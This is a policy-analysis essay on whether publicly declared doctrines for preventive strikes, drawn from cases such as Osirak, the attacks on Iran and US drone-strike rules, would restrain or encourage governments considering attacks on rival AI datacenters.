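Governments were far more divided over the attacks on Iran than they had been over the Osirak raid in 1981. Russia, China and most Arab states condemned the attacks. The G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and said that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. The Security Council, which had unanimously condemned the Osirak raid, passed no resolution against these attacks.

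Forty years of repeating the Begin doctrine may have helped make such attacks acceptable. But Iran in 2025 was also a much less sympathetic victim than Iraq had been. It had enriched uranium that none of its civilian reactors needed, had obstructed inspectors and had supplied weapons to groups that were fighting Israel. The American government had also taken part in the attack and could veto any resolution against it.

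The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants. The Pentagon estimated that they had set the programme back by one to two years, while an early assessment by an American intelligence agency put the delay at only months. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of the stock. A few days after the first attack, Chellaney predicted that it might make an Iranian bomb inevitable.

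On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, before inspectors had been able to account for the uranium. This war was much larger and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start. Trump urged Iranians to take over their government, and the American ambassador told the Security Council that the goals included Iran's missiles, navy and support for armed groups as well as its nuclear programme. A threat against one kind of weapon had become a reason for attacking most of the Iranian state. Article XII of the draft AI treaty would forbid this kind of widening, since it rules out using an attack on an AI project to change a regime.

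Iran retaliated against its Gulf neighbours as well as its attackers, and its targets included Amazon's datacenters. In March the Council condemned Iran's attacks on those neighbours but not the attack that had started the war. Iran had also begun to use the same language as its enemies. In January, when a second attack already looked likely, its defence council hinted that Iran might not wait to be hit before acting. It is too early to tell whether Iran's new leaders will conclude that they need a bomb or that they can't risk trying to build one.

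| Case | Announcement | Did the target stop? | Did the announcing state strike? | Did others copy the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | The Begin doctrine, two days after the raid | No, it began a covert weapons programme | It had already struck, and did so again elsewhere in 2007 and 2025 | India planned a similar raid, then dropped it |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | None for this strike, though the Begin doctrine still stood | Apparently | Yes, without confirming the target until 2018 | There was no new claim to copy |
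| United States, 2002 | A strategy of acting against emerging threats, six months before the Iraq war | Iraq had already stopped, Libya stopped, Iran stopped in part, and North Korea did not | Only against Iraq, on a different legal ground | Yes, at least seven governments in speeches or plans |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2012 to 2026 | Several public lines, one of them redrawn in 2025 | It cut back under the 2015 deal and expanded again after the United States left | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 | Iran hinted at striking first |

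### A wider count of attacks

A handful of famous cases might be unrepresentative. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tested statistically what made such cases more likely. Including the attacks that governments considered and dropped is a strength, because a list of bombings would miss cases like Kahuta.

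*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* found three things that made a state more likely to attack or consider attacking: a past violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and foreign-policy interests that diverged from the target's. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter states, and worries about international condemnation did not appear to affect their willingness to strike. FORRT's catalogue of attempts to repeat published research records that another team re-ran the analysis in 2020 and got the same result for past violent conflict. The estimated effect was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006. Because the re-run used the original data and code, it shows that the calculations were right but not that the data were complete.

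If condemnation makes no difference to a government, the cases for and against declared doctrines are both weaker, because neither a softer reaction abroad nor the embarrassment of exceeding published limits would matter much to it. In the earlier arithmetic, a government strikes when pB > C + R, where R is the harm from reprisals. If B, the benefit of stopping a rival, is vast, changing R hardly affects the decision. With B = 100 and C = 2, cutting R from 4 to 0 lowers the required confidence, p, only from 6% to 2%, so the government would strike on weak evidence either way.

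Two of the cases above point the other way. India feared condemnation in the 1980s, and Bush feared a backlash in 2007, after the period that Fuhrmann and Kreps studied. These decisions are compatible with their finding, since a factor can influence some leaders without having a detectable effect across the whole sample. They suggest that an announced reason matters most to a government that isn't desperate. India and the United States could tolerate the risk they were considering removing, while Israel in 1981 believed it could not.

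Past conflict also explains the timing of the attacks better than the doctrines do. Good Authority, a political-science site, noted before the strikes on Iran that only two peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities had taken place since 1941, both by Israel against states it had fought in earlier wars. Israel and Iran had no such history until April and October 2024, when Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel and Israel struck back, destroying some of Iran's air defences. Israel attacked the nuclear programme eight months later, under a doctrine that had been the same for more than forty years.

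### Successful threats leave little evidence

Successful threats are hard to find in this record. If a government gives up on a weapon before anyone notices because it expects a rival to bomb the laboratory, there is no attack to count and perhaps no programme either. Downes and Glaser (2024) describe a related problem in *Compelling with the Bomb*. They argue that both sides of the debate over whether nuclear threats can force concessions have drawn unwarranted conclusions, mainly because most studies neglect strategic selection. States choose when to make threats and when to resist them, so the crises scholars can observe are not a random sample.

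An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that without any doctrine, 20 states start weapons programmes and their rivals bomb 4 of them, or 20%. Now suppose an announced doctrine deters 12 of the 20 from starting. The other 8 are the most determined, and rivals bomb 4 of those, or 50%. A historian who could see only the programmes that went ahead would conclude that announcing a doctrine had more than doubled the chance of an attack. In fact the doctrine would have prevented 12 programmes without changing the number of attacks.

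Doctrines can also seem to cause more attacks than they do, because governments often announce them when they already want to strike. Begin declared his after bombing Osirak. When the American strategy appeared in September 2002, Bush's government was already seeking support for confronting Iraq. If a government publishes a legal reason because it has decided to attack, the publication comes before the attack but doesn't cause it.

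Other errors make doctrines look more effective than they are. People can wrongly credit a threat when a state gives up a weapon, as some did with Libya, even if sanctions or a change of leadership did more. States also give up weapons for reasons unrelated to bombing. In the 1970s the United States got South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work by threatening to withdraw the protection they depended on.

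Threats of attack sometimes have visible partial success. In 1969, during a border conflict, Soviet officials let it be known that they were considering an attack on China's nuclear sites, and one of them asked an American diplomat how Washington would react. China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, agreed to talks about the border but went on testing. A list of bombings would include neither the talks nor the continued testing.

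There are too few cases for any statistical method to separate these explanations. The record does show that a state can be attacked after it has stopped its weapons programme, as Iraq was in 2003, and that a doctrine can stand for decades without forcing the state that announced it to strike. It can't show how often these things happen, or whether an announcement makes an attack more likely overall.

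### Where an AI project differs from a reactor

Osirak and al-Kibar were tempting targets partly because each was the one essential site in a programme years from producing a weapon. Iran had several important sites in 2025, and its enriched uranium may have survived the bombing. The AI industries of the United States and China are spread over far more sites than Iran's nuclear programme. A strike could still interrupt one training run, but it would resemble the attacks on Iran more than the raid on Osirak.

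Bombing doesn't destroy knowledge in either field, and AI developers can recover faster. Iraq needed most of a decade to approach a weapon by its new route, while an AI laboratory with a saved copy of its model needs only replacement chips. The leading AI states have already mastered their technology, and the Belfer Center brief expects attacks to backfire most against states that have done so, because they can rebuild quickly and have more reason to finish.

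Begin said that Israel had to bomb the reactor before it started up, because bombing it later would have covered Baghdad in radiation. With an AI project, the last chance to attack comes just before the developer finishes the model and copies it elsewhere. A government that believed in the danger would feel the same pressure to attack early, with less evidence. It would also have one less reason to hesitate, because damaging chips doesn't release radiation.

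States have agreed rules for nuclear programmes that they lack for AI. In 1981 other governments could judge the Osirak raid by a treaty Iraq had signed and inspections it had accepted, and Syria's concealment counted against it in 2007. If a state bombed a datacenter, other governments would have no agreed standard for deciding whether the victim had broken a rule. They would probably side with their allies, much as they did over Iran.

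The difference in power may be the most important. Every completed preventive attack on a nuclear programme has been against a state without nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann notes that none of the targets was a democracy. Some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Moscow considered striking China in 1969, but both governments decided against it. Only Iraq, already under bombardment in 1991, fired at the reactor of a nuclear-armed state, and it missed. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the cases most like theirs are those in which governments decided not to attack. A third country with a large datacenter but no nuclear weapons is in the position Iraq was in.

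## Whether a published legal reason holds back the state that publishes it

There have been too few attacks on weapons programmes to show whether announcing a legal reason makes a government more careful or more ready to attack. Survey experiments can test parts of the question on thousands of people by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story, so any large difference in their answers probably comes from the part that changed. The United States has also published rules for drone strikes outside its war zones, and later presidents have rewritten them, which gives some evidence of how a government treats its own rules.

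### Legal criticism at home

Published limits can restrain a government if its voters object when it breaks them. Kreps and Wallace (2016), in *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*, tested whether legal arguments change Americans' views of drone strikes. In September 2013 they had about 2,000 adults read different arguments. In some versions the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, defended the strikes as effective or lawful. In others the UN or a human-rights group said the strikes were ineffective, violated other countries' sovereignty or endangered civilians too much. A comparison group read no argument.

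Legal criticism of US drone strikes from the UN or the human-rights group cut approval of the strikes by 6 to 8 percentage points, according to *International law and US public support for drone strikes*, Kreps and Wallace's summary of their study on OpenGlobalRights. Criticism that the strikes didn't work had about half that effect, and the Joint Chiefs' arguments had very little. This is some evidence against the idea that a published legal reason licenses attacks by winning over voters, because the government's legal case gained it hardly any new support. But most Americans already supported the strikes, so there was little room for support to rise.

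A drop of 6 to 8 points in public support would not stop a president from ordering a single attack. Kreps and Wallace think public opinion affects how long a government can keep using force more than whether it starts. A raid on one datacenter would be over before opinion could turn, but a government that had to bomb replacement datacenters for years would need lasting support.

Approval from an outside body also affects public support for using force. Hanchett (2022), in *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare*, reports a Cornell survey in which strikes gained support and legitimacy when organisations such as the UN approved them. Mazepus and colleagues (2024), in *What drives support for armed humanitarian intervention?*, asked more than 1,500 Dutch citizens about sending troops to stop mass atrocities. Security Council authorisation affected support more than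 whether the mission had an 80% or a 20% chance of success. A state that writes its own legal justification lacks such an endorsement, like the Joint Chiefs in the American experiment.

Legal criticism can also backfire. Krebs (2020) argues, partly from a 2017 experiment on about 2,000 Jewish Israelis, that describing wartime events in legal terms provokes anger and denial. The Israelis were judging their own army in a nearby conflict, while the Americans were judging strikes in distant countries. People who thought a rival was about to gain power over them might react more like the Israelis.

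Voters may enforce limits better when the limits are easy to see. *Contemplating Conquest*, by Cavari, Efrat and Yair, found that Israeli respondents were more willing to support military control of the Syrian territory Israel seized in December 2024 than settlement or annexation of it. This is a reason to expect some effect from Article XII's ban on using a strike to take territory.

General rules against preventive war seem weaker. In a November 2003 survey, 76% of Americans agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat, according to Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*. But the survey's author concluded that Americans had no general norm against preventive war, because they did not reliably apply the principle to specific threats. A declared doctrine describes a specific threat, so it might weaken the objection that would otherwise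 restrain the state that publishes it.

### Breaking a promise and dropping a threat

A declared doctrine combines a threat with an assurance, and the assurance amounts to a promise. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested how voters respond when a president breaks either kind of commitment in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans online and told them that one country had invaded another. In the scenario, the president either promised to stay out or threatened to send troops if the attack continued, and then either sent troops or did not. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information, which military experts agreed with.

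| What the president had said | What the president did | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Would send troops | Did not send them | 29% |
| Would send troops | Did not send them, citing new information | 65% |

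Carrying out a threat earned the president 24 points more approval than dropping it, while keeping a promise to stay out earned only 10 points more than breaking it. A president who had published both commitments would therefore face more pressure to attack after someone crossed the line than to hold back when nobody had. The gap may be wider, because when other researchers repeated the experiment in 2021, reported in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), the president still lost support by dropping a threat but lost none by breaking a promise to stay out.

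New information removes nearly all the penalty for breaking the promise. Almost any government that bombed an AI project would say it had new intelligence, so it would face little penalty. New information also makes the commitment trap easier to escape. A president who said analysts no longer believed a Chinese laboratory had crossed the line might gain approval by holding back. This would reduce K, the penalty for doing nothing after a public threat, in the earlier arithmetic. But respondents only had to accept that the information existed, while a real president would face opponents who disputed it.

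The threat in the experiment was also more exact than the promise. Levy and colleagues suspect that respondents understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". A doctrine that stated exactly which projects were safe from attack might make a broken promise more obvious, and so more damaging to the state that broke it.

A vague threat seems to commit a president to much less than an explicit one. In another experiment, 1,001 Americans read about a North Korean chemical attack on Okinawa that killed 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. A fictional president had earlier threatened either an "overwhelming and devastating" response or an explicitly nuclear one. Using only conventional weapons lowered the president's approval after the explicit threat but not after the vague one. After the vague threat, respondents liked a nuclear response less than a conventional one. Neither threat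 made people more likely to want nuclear weapons used.

The closest equivalent under a declared doctrine would be a president who promised to bomb a datacenter and then launched a cyberattack instead. The experiment suggests that voters would punish the president only if the doctrine had named bombing. This is a reason to leave the means vague, although a rival might then take the threat less seriously.

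### What an excuse is worth abroad

If publishing a legal reason licenses attacks, it more likely does so through foreign reactions. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, asked about 2,800 Americans and 285 officials with foreign-policy responsibilities in nine countries how severely their own government should punish a foreign country accused of breaking international law. The stories included an invasion of a neighbouring state and the mass arrest of opposition members.

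The accused government either refused to comment, denied the facts, called the law obsolete or claimed that special circumstances justified its actions. In the invasion story, the special circumstance was self-defence against countries that harbour terrorists. Across the invasion and arrests stories combined, claiming special circumstances worked best, cutting Americans' willingness to punish by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. Denial cut it by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and calling the law obsolete had no clear effect.

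A declared doctrine that claims self-defence offers the same kind of excuse, so Morse and Pratt's results suggest that it could reduce R, the losses from reprisals, even if the legal argument was poor. Some respondents also read that a UN expert body had rejected the excuse. In the invasion story, the body called the attack a flagrant violation of international law. The rejection restored only a little over a third of the lost willingness to punish.

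Denials were much easier to rebut. Once the UN body said the evidence confirmed the violation, willingness to punish returned to the level it had when the government refused to comment. A state that secretly sabotaged an AI project and denied it would therefore rely on nobody finding good evidence. Publishing a legal justification would make the state less vulnerable to exposure, which is the opposite of what supporters of restraint want.

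The excuse had a particularly large effect on officials from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, reducing their willingness to punish by three quarters of a standard deviation. It had no significant effect on officials from India, Pakistan, South Africa, Nigeria and the Philippines. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and only about 2% of the officials invited took part. If the difference is real, a Western government's doctrine would mostly reassure its own allies.

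Morse and Pratt compared an excuse offered after an attack with no comment, so they did not test whether announcing the excuse years earlier has any further effect. An early announcement might make the excuse look less like one invented afterward. It would also give other governments time to reject it before anyone had to decide how to respond to an attack.

### The American rules for drone strikes

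American drone policy is a longer-running example of a published standard. From 2010, officials in Barack Obama's administration defended the strikes in a series of speeches. In March of that year Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and its allies and could also act in self-defence. In May 2013 Obama signed the Presidential Policy Guidance and published a summary. Outside areas of active hostilities, American forces could kill only someone who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans and whom it was not feasible to capture. They also had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt.

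A Justice Department paper that leaked in February 2013 had already stretched the word "imminent", arguing that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. The full guidance stayed secret until a lawsuit led to its release in 2016, so people reading the summary in 2013 could not have known how far it applied. Kreps and Wallace, replying to a critic in Just Security's *Public Opinion, International Law, and Drone Strikes*, mention accounts that operations in Pakistan were exempt from the guidance. They add that the United States apparently went on killing people without enough evidence that they were fighters.

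The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in London, counted 128 strikes in Pakistan in 2010, 75 in 2011 and 50 in 2012. After the guidance the number kept falling, to 27 in 2013, 25 in 2014, 13 in 2015 and 3 in 2016. But it had already been falling by about 37% a year before the guidance. At that rate there would have been about 31 strikes in 2013, 20 in 2014 and 12 in 2015, which is close to what happened. Al-Qaeda had lost many of its leaders, Pakistan objected more strongly to the strikes, and American troops were leaving Afghanistan. Any of these could explain the decline without the guidance.

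The speeches don't explain the peak in 2010 either. Strikes in Pakistan had been rising steeply since 2008, before officials began to defend them in public.

The guidance may have affected how the strikes were conducted more than how many there were. Kreps and Wallace write that the rate of civilian casualties seems to have declined, especially after 2013. By the lower estimates they cite, civilians made up about 7% of those killed between 2002 and 2014. Near certainty could still be wrong, as when a strike near the Afghan border in January 2015 killed an American and an Italian hostage, although the CIA had watched the site for hundreds of hours. An intelligence service trying to find out who directs the research in a foreign datacenter would have a harder task.

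Later presidents changed the rules easily. In March 2017 Donald Trump exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia, and that autumn he replaced the guidance with looser rules that no longer required a target to be an imminent threat. From 2016 to 2017, strikes rose from about 40 to more than 120 in Yemen and from 14 to 35 in Somalia, where they reached 63 in 2019. Joe Biden suspended Trump's rules on his first day in office and issued stricter ones in 2022. Trump loosened them again early in 2025, and strikes in Somalia rose from about ten in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.

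These increases look like a licensing effect, but a president who wants more strikes has a reason to loosen the rules first. Strikes in Yemen also fell to 36 in 2018 while the looser rules were still in force, so permission alone did not keep the number of strikes high.

None of these changes needed the consent of Congress or an ally. If a president issued a doctrine on AI sabotage in the same way, a rival would have to assume that the doctrine's assurances might last only until the next president took office. A treaty with a review like the one in Article XII would be harder for one government to rewrite.

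The legal reasoning also spread beyond the enemy officials had designed it for. In September 2025 the American military began destroying boats that it said were smuggling drugs, killing more than 100 people by the end of the year. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, much as Koh had said of al-Qaeda. Unlike the cartels, al-Qaeda had attacked the United States, and Congress had authorised force against it. Trump might well have ordered the attacks without Koh's precedent, but the legal category was already familiar, and the officials who developed it would not have trusted his administration with it.

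### Iran's attacks and its list of targets

Iran gave a legal reason for striking Amazon's datacenters and then publicly named more datacenters as targets. The case is relevant even though the strikes were wartime retaliation and their stated aim had nothing to do with stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, causing fires and power cuts, and a drone soon damaged a third in Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that the drone in Bahrain may have missed its target or been aimed at something else nearby. On 5 March, according to Moffet and Travers, American and Israeli forces responded by bombing at least two datacenters in Tehran. Iran then extended its threats to other companies, and the Revolutionary Guard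 published a list of dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms, according to Balents's *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (2026).

Iran published the list after the strikes, so the list can't have caused them. It doesn't seem to have led to many later strikes either. Balents's late-August account mentions no later attack on a listed datacenter. When fighting flared in June, Iran fired at American military targets in Kuwait, Bahrain and Jordan, according to Small Wars Journal's *Coercive Signaling, Cognitive Warfare, or Total War?* (2026). The list may have been mainly a threat, or Iran may have lacked the means or the need to carry it out.

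Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the datacenters to "identify the role" they played in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Just Security's lawyers replied that an attacker must establish a target's role before attacking it, and must treat a building as civilian if there is doubt. They thought too little information was public to judge the strikes. Moffet and Travers called the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, but said that they could not tell whether the American and Israeli strikes in Tehran were lawful.

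Iran's best legal argument for its strikes on Amazon's datacenters comes from its enemies, the United States and Israel. They hold that an attacker who hits a building with a military use need not count damage to the civilian parts inside it, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must. If the American armed forces had been using the datacenters, Iran could therefore have defended its strikes more easily by the American standard than by the Red Cross's. The Pentagon publishes its views in a law-of-war manual, and other states can rely on them.

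The manual also restrains the United States, because it repeats the presumption that a building is civilian when its status is in doubt. American critics of a strike on a Chinese datacenter could quote that passage to their own government.

Legal labels can gradually weaken the protection of civilian objects. In their Small Wars Journal article, the lawyers John-Hopkins and Nasrolahi-Fard warn that governments call civilian objects "dual-use" as if the word alone made them targets. Governments also claim that an enemy's attack on one site entitles them to attack a similar one. Bombing datacenters in Tehran in response to attacks on datacenters in the Gulf fits that pattern, although the United States and Israel were already bombing the city. No court ruled on the strikes in the first weeks, and the Security Council issued a general condemnation of Iran's attacks on its neighbours.

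### When the rival can hit back

None of the drone strikes carried a serious risk of nuclear retaliation. An attack on a Chinese or American datacenter would, and that risk might matter more than anything in a legal text.

Surveys about North Korea come closer to this situation. In 2019 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a survey of 3,000 Americans. According to The National Interest's *Poll*, more than a third supported a preventive attack if North Korea resumed tests of missiles that could reach the United States, and 33% would have supported a nuclear first strike however many civilians it killed. Such a strike would violate the UN Charter, as the international relations blog Duck of Minerva pointed out, but a third of respondents still supported one.

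Some supporters of the strike seem to have been thinking about their own safety. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) criticises the survey for leaving out diplomacy and American deterrence, and quotes one supporter as saying "with strike 10 percent chance of retaliation, without strike, 100 percent chance". A doctrine that describes a rival's AI project as a threat to national survival invites the same reasoning, that waiting is more dangerous than attacking.

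World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* summarises two experiments in which respondents were less likely to support a nuclear strike if researchers told them about the risk of retaliation. In a separate experiment on 3,000 Americans, answers matched several basic rules of the law of war even though the researchers hadn't mentioned the law. Only the wish to avoid American military deaths outweighed both legal and moral concerns.

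Officials may share these concerns, but there is less evidence about officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first, but the experiment involved only non-nuclear adversaries, so respondents did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

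The earlier arithmetic, in which a government strikes when p > (C + R) / B, can show how much retaliation might matter. Suppose that R, the cost of reprisals, has two parts, a diplomatic cost D and a chance q of nuclear retaliation that would cost N. The condition becomes

p > (C + D + qN) / B.

If B = 20, C = 2, D = 4, N = 1,000 and q = 1%, the government has to be 80% sure before it strikes. If a published legal reason persuaded every other country to forgive the attack, D would fall to zero and the threshold to 60%. If the announcement instead left D at 4 but convinced the rival that the strike was limited, cutting the chance of nuclear retaliation, q, to 0.5%, the threshold would fall to 55%, a bigger drop than from removing all the diplomatic damage. If the announcement made the rival promise to retaliate and raised q to 1.5%, the threshold would be 105%, and no amount of evidence would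 justify a strike.

The most important effect of a doctrine aimed at a nuclear power would therefore be on that power's plans. A known escalation ladder might reassure that power, as MAIM's supporters hope. But if China's government adopted the red line Hu Xijin has proposed around Chinese datacenters, retaliation would become more likely.

If the target has no nuclear weapons and no protector, qN drops out. The government in the example would then strike if it were at least 30% sure, and a legal reason that halved the diplomatic damage would lower that threshold to 20%. The foreign reaction that Morse and Pratt measured would be most of what the attacker had to fear, so a published legal reason would most encourage attacks on the countries least able to retaliate.
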